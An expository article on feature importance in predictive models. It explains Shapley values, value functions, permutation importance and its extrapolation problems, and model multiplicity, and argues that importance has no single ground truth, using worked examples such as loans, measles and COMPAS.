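# Why feature importance has no ground truth, and how a definition is chosen

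## What a feature importance score measures

Feature importance, which many statisticians call variable importance, measures how much each input matters to a predictive model or to the outcome the model predicts. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and existing debts and return the chance of default. An importance method gives each of these inputs a number. A rejected applicant may want the numbers to learn what counted against them, and an auditor may want them to check whether the model discriminates. A biologist with a model of drug response may care little about the model and want to know which genes to test next. Many methods exist, and they can rank the same model's features in different orders. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) says that the methods differ primarily in how they define importance.

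The model is usually written as a function f. Its input x = (x_1, ..., x_d) consists of d features, and its output f(x) predicts an outcome y. For the bank, y is whether the borrower defaults. Learning about defaults requires data from the world, but anyone with access to f can change an input and see the new prediction.

### Three questions that share a name

Calling a feature x_j important can mean that changing it changes y itself, that losing it makes predictions of y less accurate, or that changing it changes the prediction f(x), whether or not the prediction is any good. Mase and colleagues treat these as separate issues and credit the distinction to Jiang and Owen's *Quasi-regression with shrinkage* (2003).

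Suppose a model forecasts rain from a barometer reading. Moving the needle by hand changes the forecast but doesn't cause rain, so the reading has no causal importance for the rain itself. Removing the barometer makes the forecasts worse. But if there is a second barometer next to it, a model refitted to that one is almost as accurate as the original.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the distinction exact by defining, for each question, when x_j has no importance. For the causal question, x_j is null if the distribution of y is the same whatever value an intervention gives x_j. For accuracy, the importance of x_j is R_−j − R_all, where R_all is the lowest expected error that models in a chosen class can reach with all the features and R_−j is the lowest they can reach without x_j, and x_j is null when this difference is zero. For the prediction, x_j is null if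 some function g of the other features alone matches f at every input. This last condition depends only on f. The accuracy condition depends on the population, the class of models and how errors are scored, while the causal condition depends on facts that cannot be computed from f. Raskutti and colleagues regard these as different scientific questions, not as competing estimates of a single quantity.

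An analyst can measure how much accuracy depends on x_j in two ways. One is to refit the model without x_j and see how much the errors grow. The other, which Leo Breiman proposed for random forests in 2001, is to keep the model, shuffle (permute) the values of x_j among the cases, and see how much the errors grow. The two methods can give different scores. If the rain model averages two barometers, refitting it without one of them barely increases the errors, but shuffling one barometer's readings while keeping the model makes many forecasts worse. The paper on the R package *xplainfi* (2026) treats such scores as measures of reliance under a particular scheme, such as permutation or refitting, and distinguishes them from general measures of statistical dependence.

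Explaining an algorithm's decision requires asking which features affected the prediction, rather than which ones cause the outcome. Mase and colleagues give the examples of an applicant whom an algorithm refuses a loan and a patient whom it sends to intensive care. If the algorithm used a variable with no causal effect on the outcome, the explanation should show this, but a causal score would hide it. The opposite mistake, reading a score about the prediction as a causal one, is also common. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve the word "attribution" for dividing one prediction among its features, and they consider confusing it with causal analysis a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains.

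### Local and global scores

A local score describes one prediction, while a global score describes a whole population or data set. In a linear model f(x) = β_0 + β_1x_1 + ... + β_dx_d, the coefficient β_j is a common global score, and the product β_jx_j is a reasonable local one, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. However, the product implicitly compares x_j with zero, which is an odd baseline for a feature such as blood pressure.

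Global scores depend on who is in the population, even when the model stays the same. Mase and colleagues illustrate this with measles. Suppose that an immunized person who is exposed to the virus has a 3% chance of catching it, an unimmunized person who is exposed has a 90% chance, and nobody else catches it. With these same risks, exposure is the more important variable in a population where hardly anyone is immune or exposed, and immunity is more important where almost everyone is immune and exposed.

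### Hybrid points and value functions

To explain a prediction f(x), an analyst changes features and sees how the prediction changes. Most methods change some features and hold the rest fixed. This produces a hybrid point, an artificial input that takes some of its values from one observation and the rest from another. *Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) illustrates a hybrid with nine features, which takes features 1, 3, 7 and 8 from an observation z and the other five from x. The difference between f at the hybrid and f(x) gives some information about features 1, 3, 7 and 8 as a group. However, the hybrid may not resemble any case that could really occur.

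For a set u of features, let (x_u, z_−u) be the hybrid that takes the features in u from x and all the others from z. Each hybrid tests only one set, but game-theoretic methods for dividing credit among individual features need a number for every set u, from the empty set ∅ to the full set, which makes 2^d numbers in all. The value function v assigns each set u a number v(u), which measures what the features in u achieve when only they are known or set. In a local explanation, v(u) is usually some version of the prediction one would make from the features in u alone, and v of the full set is f(x). In a global explanation, v(u) can be R², the share of the variance in y that a linear regression on the features in u explains, and the resulting scores describe the whole data set.

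The obvious credit for feature j is the increment v(u ∪ {j}) − v(u), the change in value when j is added to a set of features u. But this increment can depend on which features are already in u, and there are 2^(d−1) sets to which j could be added.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley dealt with this difficulty in 1953, with people in place of features. In an example that Owen takes from the Bank for International Settlements, A, B and C earn 15 million dollars together. Each of them alone would have earned 4 million, A and B together 9 million, A and C 10 million, and B and C 11 million. Shapley's rule assembles the team one person at a time, credits each newcomer with the resulting rise in earnings, and averages these credits over all six orders of arrival. A comes first in two orders and adds 4 million each time. A adds 5 million when joining B alone and 6 million when joining C alone.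 In the two orders where A comes last, the total rises from 11 to 15 million, so A again adds 4 million. A's average is 27/6, or 4.5 million. The same calculation gives B 5 million and C 5.5 million.

Written for features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_u w(u) × (v(u ∪ {j}) − v(u)), with w(u) = |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set u that does not contain j, and |u| is the number of features in u. The weight w(u) is the probability that the features before j in a random order are exactly those in u. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Exact calculation takes d × 2^(d−1) increments, so when there are many features, analysts often use a random sample of orders instead.

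Shapley derived the formula from four axioms, and no other rule satisfies all of them.

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Dummy: if j adds nothing to any set, so that v(u ∪ {j}) = v(u) for every u without j, then φ_j = 0.
- Symmetry: if j and k add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, then φ_j = φ_k.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, then each feature's score under v is the sum of its scores under those two.

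Shapley assumed that v(∅) = 0. The efficiency axiom above has the more general form used in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023), which suits prediction better because a model's average output is rarely zero. Mase and colleagues find dummy and symmetry compelling and additivity more debatable, and researchers disagree about whether the axioms justify the score for a predictive model. All four axioms are conditions on v alone, so they don't determine importance scores for a model f until someone has chosen how to derive v from f.

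### Three ways to fill in the missing features

Most models cannot run with some features missing, so defining v(u) means deciding what to put in place of the features outside u. Three choices are common. In the formulas, x is the case to explain, b is a fixed reference input, Z is a random case from the data, and E is the average over such cases.

Baseline: v(u) = f(x_u, b_−u)

Interventional: v(u) = E( f(x_u, Z_−u) )

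Conditional: v(u) = E( f(Z) | Z_u = x_u )

The baseline version fills in missing features with their values from a baseline b, which might be a typical case, the average of all cases or a row of zeros. Its scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and they can change a lot when b changes. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model in which gender is one of the features and b is all zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under the reverse coding, although the model and the person are the same.

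The other two versions replace the single reference with applicants from the data, but differ in which applicants they use. Suppose only an applicant's age, 22, is in u. The interventional value function pairs the age of 22 with the incomes and debts of random applicants of every age, and averages the predictions. The conditional one averages the predictions for applicants who are 22. If 22-year-olds earn less than most applicants, only the conditional average reflects that.

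The names vary from paper to paper. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the interventional version random baseline Shapley, because it amounts to drawing b at random from the data and averaging. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal", partly because "interventional" can suggest a change to the applicant's real circumstances, when only the numbers that go into the model are changed. Hama and colleagues reasonably count the baseline version as interventional too, because it also sets some features without regard to how the others depend on them. Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent of one another, and that correlation among the features makes them differ.

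### An example in full

Mase and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand. It has three features, each either 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely, so the features are independent. The model is f_1(x) = x_1 − 2x_2, which doesn't depend on x_3. The case to explain is (0, 0, 0).

The model predicts 0 for that case. It predicts 1 when x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, −2 when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, and −1 when both equal 1. The value of x_3 makes no difference. The average prediction over the eight combinations is −1/2, so the prediction for the explained case is 1/2 above average, and the scores have to divide that 1/2 among the features.

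With the conditional value function, v(u) is the average prediction over the combinations that agree with (0, 0, 0) on the features in u.

| Features in u | Combinations that agree | Their predictions | v(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1, −1 | −1/2 |
| 1 | x_1 = 0 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| 2 | x_2 = 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | x_3 = 0 | 0, −2, 1, −1 | −1/2 |
| 1, 2 | x_1 = x_2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
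| 1, 3 | x_1 = x_3 = 0 | 0, −2 | −1 |
| 2, 3 | x_2 = x_3 = 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0) only | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 comes first in two of the six orders, and there it takes the value from −1/2 to −1. Joining feature 2 alone, it takes the value from 1/2 to 0. Joining feature 3 alone, it takes it from −1/2 to −1. In the two orders where it comes last, the value goes from 1/2 to 0. Every one of these increments is −1/2, and therefore

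φ_1 = (1/6) × (2 × (−1/2) + (−1/2) + (−1/2) + 2 × (−1/2)) = −1/2

Feature 2 raises the value by 1 whichever set it joins (from −0.5 to 0.5, or from −1 to 0), so φ_2 = 1. Feature 3 never changes the value, so φ_3 = 0. The scores −0.5, 1 and 0 sum to 0.5, which is the prediction (0) minus the average (−0.5), as efficiency requires.

The score for x_1 is negative, although its coefficient in the model is positive, because the case has the low value of x_1, which lowers its prediction. The low value of x_2 raises the prediction because x_2 has a negative coefficient. The increments do not depend on the order here because the model adds up separate terms and the features are independent. If the model included a product such as x_1x_2, the increments generally would depend on the order, and averaging over orders would affect the result.

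The interventional version gives the same three numbers. For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional score as β_j(x_j − m_j), where m_j is the average of feature j. Each average is 1/2, so the scores are 1 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/2, −2 × (0 − 1/2) = 1, and 0 for the feature whose coefficient is 0. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the scores are instead −1, 2 and 0. They sum to f_1(0, 0, 0) − f_1(1, 1, 1) = 0 − (−1) = 1.

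x_3 would score zero under the baseline and interventional versions whatever the data looked like, because f_1 ignores it. Its conditional score is zero only because the features are independent, and ruling out just one of the eight combinations is enough to make it nonzero.

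## Why there is no true importance to recover

Researchers often say that feature importance has no ground truth, meaning no known correct answer against which to check a score. They use this phrase to make two different claims. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used it about image classifiers, reasoning that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. On this view, a correct answer exists but is hidden in a network too complicated to read, and an importance score is an estimate of that answer, which can be more or less accurate. When Hooker and colleagues tried their test on artificial data, which they had designed so that only 4 of 16 features carried information about the label, they took the correct ranking as known.

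Hama and colleagues cite that paper for the same phrase but give a different reason. They argue that methods typically differ in how they define importance, not in how they estimate an agreed definition. If so, importance is better compared to the size of a city. When one city has more people and another has more land, you can't determine which is really bigger, even with a thorough survey.

Feature importance methods can disagree even with full access to the model, which suggests that they measure different things rather than estimate one hidden truth. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, consider a rejected loan applicant and an algorithm whose formula is fully available. Anyone can use the formula to check whether a hypothetical applicant would get the loan, but the methods still disagree about why this one did not. They call the choice among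 definitions "essentially a philosophical one". No future event will show which explanation of a past refusal was right, whereas forecasting methods can be compared on future data.

A score can still be wrong, because it has an exact value once an analyst has fixed a definition. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values are −1/2, 1 and 0, so a shortcut that returned 0.7 for x_2 would be in error. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025), which deals with estimating rankings from samples, assumes that each feature has an inherent importance, but adds that this importance depends on the model and the metric, and that each method may define "a distinct ground truth". Within one definition, then, the true value exists but may take too much computation to find. The claim that no single true importance exists across definitions is stronger, because it would hold even if every such value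 could be computed exactly.

### Which changes to count

The argument for the stronger claim starts from the undisputed fact that anyone who can run a model can compute how any single change to its input affects the prediction.

To turn such differences into a score, the analyst has to choose the feature's starting and ending values, how to set the other features, and how to combine the differences. Mase and colleagues describe several methods that differ in these choices. The oldest kind of sensitivity analysis takes the slope of f at a default input. Morris's 1991 method takes small steps from many starting points. Global sensitivity analysis, common in climate and engineering models, compares random inputs with one another. The table also includes permutation importance and the baseline Shapley value.

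| Method | Change to feature j | Other features | How the differences combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at a default input | An infinitesimal step | Stay at the default | Size of the slope |
| Morris's method | A small step from points on a grid | Random, independent values | Mean and spread of the differences |
| Global sensitivity analysis | From one random value to another | Random values, some of which may change too | Average of squares |
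| Permutation importance | From a case's own value to another case's | Stay at the case's own values | Growth in prediction error |
| Baseline Shapley value | From the baseline value to the case's own | Every mix of baseline and own values | Weighted average |

Small differences in the last column matter. In a plain average of Morris's steps, rises and falls can cancel, so a feature with large effects in both directions can appear to have little effect. A 2007 variant averages the absolute differences instead.

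The last premise is that the model does not determine these decisions. A model is a rule that pairs inputs with outputs. Two analysts can agree on every pair and still disagree about whether to compare a rejected applicant with the average applicant or with the average successful one.

There is more than one way to count all possible changes equally, so doing so isn't neutral. Take incomes between 10,000 and 1,000,000 dollars. If we spread them evenly, about nine in ten lie above 100,000, but if we spread their logarithms evenly, only half do. Slopes depend on the units, since the slope per thousand dollars is a thousand times the slope per dollar, and this can change whether income outranks age. Data on real applicants would supply natural weights, but we would still have to decide to use them, and to choose between last year's applicants and the whole adult population.

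If these premises hold, the methods in the table aren't estimates of the same number. Mase and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect a "bakeoff", in which algorithms compete to estimate known true attributions, to show which definition is most appropriate. Such contests have been very effective in improving prediction. Something outside the model, such as the purpose of the explanation, could still settle which definition to use.

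### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The difficulty is older than machine learning. In 1843 John Stuart Mill distinguished inferring the effects of causes from inferring the causes of effects, and *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes his warning that the first are "far more accessible to our study". The statistician Paul Holland took up the distinction in the 1980s. "What would the algorithm do if this applicant earned 10,000 dollars more?" is a question about the effect of a cause, while "Why did it refuse this applicant?" is about the causes of an effect. Mase and colleagues hold that variable importance is a question of the second kind.

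Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference through a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Their example is Juanita, who took 80 mg a day for three years and developed the disease. Before she started, she could have compared two forecasts, one with the drug and one without. Now that she has diabetes, there is nothing left to forecast, and the question is whether the drug caused it.

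Courts sometimes ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the drug. Answering requires a specific alternative, such as no Lipitor at all, 40 mg a day, or two years instead of three. It also requires a specific outcome, such as diabetes at any time or diabetes within a year of stopping. Each choice gives a different imaginary world to compare with the real one.

Even after making those choices, perfect knowledge of the risks may not give an answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of patients like Juanita develop diabetes on the drug and 50% do so without it. Suppose also that her decision to take it tells us nothing about how susceptible she was. The formula that Dawid and Musio give for the probability that the drug caused her diabetes then yields only a range:

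1 − 50/60 ≤ probability of causation ≤ 50/60

The share of cases that the drug accounts for could be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. It is 1/6 if everyone who would fall ill without the drug also falls ill with it, because the drug then accounts for only 10 of the 60 cases in every hundred people. It could be as high as 5/6 if the drug protects many people and harms many others, so that it accounts for 50 of the 60. We can't distinguish these possibilities using data on the two risks, because nobody both takes the drug and goes without it.

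A predictive model removes this doubt, because an analyst can run f on the same applicant with two different incomes and see both results. But the analyst still has to choose which imaginary world to consider, and access to f doesn't determine that choice.

Part of that choice is deciding what to hold fixed. Dawid and Musio describe lawsuits in which American states sought the extra health costs that arose because tobacco companies had kept quiet about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, people would have smoked less and lived longer, and the extra years would have brought more health costs. The suits seem to require comparison with a world in which people are healthier but live exactly as long as they did. Dawid and Musio regard the choice of what the two worlds share as "a matter of imagination rather than science", with no right answer apart from the problem at hand.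 An analyst who changes an applicant's age must likewise choose whether to hold years of employment fixed.

Their analysis covers only one possible cause. When several causes compete, they think that general philosophical accounts are not yet mature and that detailed statistical treatment may be premature. Feature importance involves several possible causes from the start, because every feature is a candidate.

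Mase and colleagues give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes when perhaps ten issues each caused an unfavorable swing of 11,000, which makes it hard to single out one issue as the reason for the defeat. Suppose there were exactly ten, each reduced the candidate's final margin by 11,000 votes, and the losses add up. Removing any one issue would have turned the defeat into a win by 1,000, so each was decisive. With none of the ten issues, the candidate would have won by 100,000, and adding any one would still have left a win by 89,000, so by this comparison none mattered. The Shapley value gives each issue a tenth of the blame, because whatever order the issues are added in, only the last turns the win into a defeat. The same vote counts therefore give an issue a share of 1, 0 or 1/10, depending on the method.

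The ranking can change too. If one issue had accounted for 30,000 lost votes, and the final margin and the other nine issues had stayed the same, all ten would still be equally decisive for the result, but that issue would matter almost three times as much as any other when measured in votes.

Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens similarly write that a "why" question has no well-defined answer in general, "even in a setting where all possible data are made available". In *Reverse Causal Questions*, Pepinsky (2013) applies this passage to a real election. Gelman and Imbens's paper, *Why ask Why?*, still argues that searching for causes makes sense as a way to check models and generate hypotheses. On that view, an importance score can usefully prompt further questions without measuring the reason.

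### Two models with nothing hidden

The argument should hold even in models simple enough to know completely. According to Mase and colleagues, the easiest setting is an additive model with independent features, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + ... + f_d(x_d). Changing one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others, and knowing one feature's value doesn't change which values of another are likely. Even so, Mase and colleagues list half a dozen reasonable global measures, including the variance of each term, its range (highest value minus lowest) and its average absolute slope.

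Suppose a model predicts the water level at a riverside town as the sum of two terms. The tide adds or subtracts 1 metre, equally often. Independently of the tide, an upstream dam fails on one day in a thousand, which adds 10 metres that day and nothing on other days.

| Term | Variance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tide | 1 | 2 |
| Dam | 0.0999 | 10 |

The tide is ten times as important as the dam when importance is measured by variance, but the dam is five times as important as the tide when it is measured by range. Both results are correct, and they differ even though everything about the model is known and the features don't interact. A ferry operator planning ordinary days would want the variance measure, while an engineer deciding the height of a flood wall would want the range.

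The measures disagree here only because they combine the differences in different ways. If a term's local score is its value on a given day minus its average value, the tide scores 1 or −1, and the dam scores −0.01 on an ordinary day and 9.99 on the day it fails. An analyst who accepts all these scores must still choose between their average square and their extremes. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes the variance of each term as the typical choice for additive models. This convention is often convenient, but the town's model gives no reason to prefer it.

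The measles example is harder because the features interact: exposure brings a risk of 0.90 without immunity but only 0.03 with it. To put the dependence on the population into figures, let a share p of people be exposed and a share q be immune, independently of each other. One measure of a feature's importance holds the other feature fixed, takes the variance of the risk as this one varies, and averages the result over the population. This gives

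exposure: p(1 − p) × ((1 − q) × 0.90² + q × 0.03²)

immunity: p × q(1 − q) × 0.87²

| Population | Exposure | Immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% exposed, 10% immune | 0.066 | 0.007 |
| 90% exposed, 90% immune | 0.007 | 0.061 |

Exposure is almost ten times as important in the top row, and immunity is about eight times as important in the bottom row, although both rows use the same model and measure.

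Even with the population fixed, importance has no single value, because some of the variance belongs to the two features jointly. In the top row, immunity explains 1% of the variance in risk if we count only what it explains by itself, and 10% if we also count what it explains jointly with the other feature. These are the closed and total Sobol' indices, two standard measures in global sensitivity analysis. A Shapley value that takes explained variance as its value function splits the joint part equally and gives about 6%. All three figures use variance to measure importance in the same model and population.

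The same problem arises with a single person. Someone who is exposed and immune has a risk of 0.03. If we ask why the risk is so low, the answer is immunity, without which it would be 0.90, but if we ask why there is any risk at all, the answer is exposure.

### Equally accurate models

An analyst who cares about the outcome itself rather than one particular model, like the biologist looking for genes to test, faces a further difficulty because many different models may predict the outcome about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Breiman as saying that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. For example, if two barometers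 always agree, a forecaster can use the first, the second or any weighted average of the two and get the same forecast.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure how much reliance on a group of features varies among models with similar error. For a single model, they define reliance as the expected error after swapping those features' values between cases, divided by the ordinary expected error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the error doubles. They then take all the models in a chosen class whose error comes within a set margin of a reference model's, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them.

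Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the tool, so they fitted models that predict its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models close to the reference in accuracy, reliance on race and sex ran from 1.00, meaning that scrambling both features didn't raise the model's error, to 1.56, meaning that it raised the error by 56%. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ran from 1.77 to 3.61. The two ranges don't overlap, so every good model in the class relied more on the second group. Some conclusions can therefore hold even when models disagree. Extending this one to COMPAS itself requires assuming, as Fisher and colleagues state, that the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS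 does.

Such ranges can be unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports a variable whose importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample of a data set and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. The first range suggests that some good models don't rely on the variable, and the second that all of them do. Rankings from one model can also be unstable. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-best trees. The correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on a bank's. Using the best hundred trees instead of the single best raised the correlation on the bank's data to 0.64, so pooling a modest number of good models recovered much of the broader ranking.

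Two models can also make the same decision about the same person and get different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, and computed Shapley-based scores for cases on which all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of pairwise comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. On 20 of the data sets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common. For COMPAS defendants whom a tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

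The 76.8% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a swap between third and fourth place is enough to count. The models agreed on a yes-or-no class but not necessarily on a probability, and their average accuracy ranged from 0.792 to 0.827. Thackshanaramana also scored the trees and the logistic regression with different algorithms, which fill in missing features differently, so some of the gap between the two may come from the scoring. The choice of scoring algorithm cannot explain the disagreement among the tree-based models, which were all scored with the same one and whose rankings had an average correlation of only 0.676.

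Multiplicity undermines the step from "this model relies on x_j" to "x_j matters for the outcome". It doesn't affect an auditor who wants to know about the one model that a bank uses. The accuracy definition, R_−j − R_all, also avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which good model the analyst fit. But it gives each of two identical barometers a score of zero, even though the forecast would be much worse if both were removed.

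### Cases where the answer is clear

Sometimes it does seem obvious which feature matters more. Let x_1 and x_2 be independent with the same distribution and the same units, and let f(x) = h(x_1) + 10h(x_2), where h is any function that isn't constant. Surely x_2 matters more, since its term has 100 times the variance and 10 times the range of the x_1 term, and 10 times the average absolute slope if h has one. Every measure that Mase and colleagues list for additive models ranks x_2 first.

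The case is clear because the choices don't affect the ranking. The model is additive, so the value at which the other feature is held doesn't matter. The features are independent, so it doesn't matter whether the other feature is allowed to change too. One term is a scaled-up copy of the other, so any sensible way of combining the differences ranks them the same. The dam example violated only this last condition, and that was enough to reverse the ranking. Clear cases are those where the definitions agree on the ranking, so they don't help in choosing between definitions that disagree. Even here, x_2 is 100 times more important by variance but 10 times by range.

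Some researchers test methods against known answers that follow from a chosen definition of importance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses 64-pixel images containing small block shapes called tetrominoes, and each image has a "ground truth" set of important pixels. The paper defines a pixel as important if it has a statistical relationship with the target, which is the class the model has to predict. Under that definition, the set is exact, and a method that marks other pixels is wrong.

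A different definition of importance would give a different answer key. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a background hum, and a second records only the hum. A model recovers the voice by subtracting the second signal from the first. If the hum is unrelated to the voice, the second signal has no statistical relationship with the target, so a method that marks it as important fails a test based on that relationship. But changing the second signal changes the model's output as much as an equal change in the first, so an answer key based on what changes the prediction would include both.

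## Inputs that could not occur

Suppose a hospital's model uses a patient's systolic blood pressure, when the heart contracts, and diastolic blood pressure, when it relaxes. One patient has readings of 95 and 60, and another has 170 and 110. A hybrid with the first patient's systolic pressure and the second patient's diastolic pressure has readings of 95 and 110, which no real patient could have because systolic pressure is always the higher of the two. Mase and colleagues give this kind of example, along with hybrids who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County or who graduated from high school before they were born.

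Researchers call the region of input space where real data lie the data manifold, and inputs outside it off-manifold. Some off-manifold inputs are logically impossible, while others are only very improbable, such as a defendant with the youngest age in the data and the most prior arrests. Sometimes a feature cannot change alone. If one variable records whether a person has children and another whether the first child is a boy, the first variable cannot change to "no" while the second stays "yes".

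A model still returns a number for any of these inputs, but that number is an extrapolation. Training fits the model to the cases it is given, and those cases don't constrain its output elsewhere. A linear regression continues in a straight line, a decision tree returns an average of training cases that may be far from the input, and a neural network can return almost anything.

### Permutation and extrapolation

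Permutation importance creates such inputs in large numbers. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces about as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use this example and then measure the damage on artificial data with ten features. The outcome was

y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_10 + noise

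Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In one version all ten were independent, and in the other x_1 and x_2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Since the features share a scale, the coefficients give a natural ranking, with x_1 to x_5 tied below x_9 and x_10. Hooker and Mentch fitted three models to 2,000 cases: a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear regression. They then shuffled each feature, ranked the features by how much the error grew, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

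When the features were independent, all three models reproduced the order of the coefficients. When x_1 and x_2 were correlated, the forests and networks ranked them above x_3, x_4 and x_5, which have the same coefficients, and frequently above x_9, which has a larger one. The linear regressions kept the correct order. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation importance of x_j is

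2β_j² × Σ_i (x_ij − m_j)²

where the sum runs over the cases and m_j is the average of feature j. Correlation with other features doesn't enter this formula.

More data only partly solved the problem. In a variant, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 to 0.8, so that both should have ranked below x_3, x_4 and x_5. In small samples, correlation made them look more important than those three. As the samples grew to 5,000 cases, the error disappeared when the correlation was weak but only shrank when it was strong.

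A version with two features shows where the error comes from. The outcome y is x_1 plus noise, and x_2 has no effect on it, but the two features are strongly correlated, so the 200 training cases lie along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling x_2 scatters points over the whole square, including two corners with almost no training data. Each tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the rectangle where an input falls. A rectangle that covers the corner with high x_1 and low x_2 must extend to the diagonal to include any cases. In some trees it reaches the diagonal where both features are high, so the prediction is high. In others it does so where both are low, so the prediction is low. The forest's average in that corner therefore depends on x_2, even though y does not. The errors of neural networks are less regular. Predictions from 100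 networks trained on such data differed much more away from the diagonal than near it.

These scores are misleading about y, which Hooker and Mentch compare them with, but they aren't wrong about the forest, whose output does change with x_2 in the empty corners.

Hooker and Mentch discuss four remedies. The first keeps the model and replaces x_j with values drawn from its distribution given the other features, so that a woman's pregnancy status is drawn from other women. The other three involve fitting a new model after dropping x_j, shuffling it in the training data, or replacing its training values with conditional draws. In the ten-feature simulation, all four gave the same ranking.

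However, this ranking did not match the ranking of the coefficients. The scores of x_1 and x_2 fell as their correlation rose, because each could stand in for the other. In the linear case, the formula above now sums the squared errors left after predicting x_j from the other features. At a correlation of 0.9, only about a fifth of the variance of x_1 remains, so x_1 gets about a fifth of the score of x_3 despite having the same coefficient. The remedies avoid extrapolation by changing the definition of importance. They measure what x_j adds to the other features instead of how strongly the prediction responds to x_j.

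The difference matters on real data too. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the forest's standard permutation score, but quite unimportant when they shuffled the temperature values and refitted the forest.

All four remedies take extra work, since the analyst needs either a new model for each feature or a model of how the features depend on one another. The final version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, has the subtitle "variable importance requires at least one more model". Refitting also produces a different model from the one the bank uses, which is the one an auditor wants to know about. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three methods that reduce or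 eliminate extrapolation, including a conditional version of the model reliance measure that Fisher and colleagues applied to COMPAS.

### A model that predicts zero for every possible case

Shapley values based on hybrids have the same problem, and the three-feature example is small enough to show it exactly. Suppose now that (1, 1, 0) cannot occur and that the other seven combinations are equally common. Mase and colleagues' second model is

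f_2(x) = x_1x_2(1 − x_3)

This model outputs 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 everywhere else, so it predicts 0 for every case that could exist. The case to explain is again (0, 0, 0).

The interventional value function sets the features in u to 0 and fills in the others from the seven observed cases. If u is empty, the inputs are the observed cases, and v(∅) = 0. If u contains feature 1 or feature 2, the product is always 0. If u = {3}, setting x_3 to 0 in the observed case (1, 1, 1) creates the impossible input (1, 1, 0), for which the model predicts 1. The other six inputs give 0, so v({3}) = 1/7.

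Feature 3 comes first in two of the six orders, where it raises the value from 0 to 1/7, and it changes nothing in the other four. Feature 1 matters only in the order 3, 1, 2, where it lowers the value from 1/7 back to 0. Feature 2 does the same in the order 3, 2, 1. Therefore

φ_1 = φ_2 = (1/6) × (−1/7) = −1/42

φ_3 = (2/6) × (1/7) = 1/21

The scores sum to 0, as efficiency requires, because the prediction for this case equals the average. But they seem to show that x_3 raises the prediction and the other two features lower it, even though every possible case has a prediction of 0. With the baseline version and a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the scores are −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which are seven times as large. Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues advocate, averages predictions for observed cases only. Those predictions are all 0, so its three scores are also 0.

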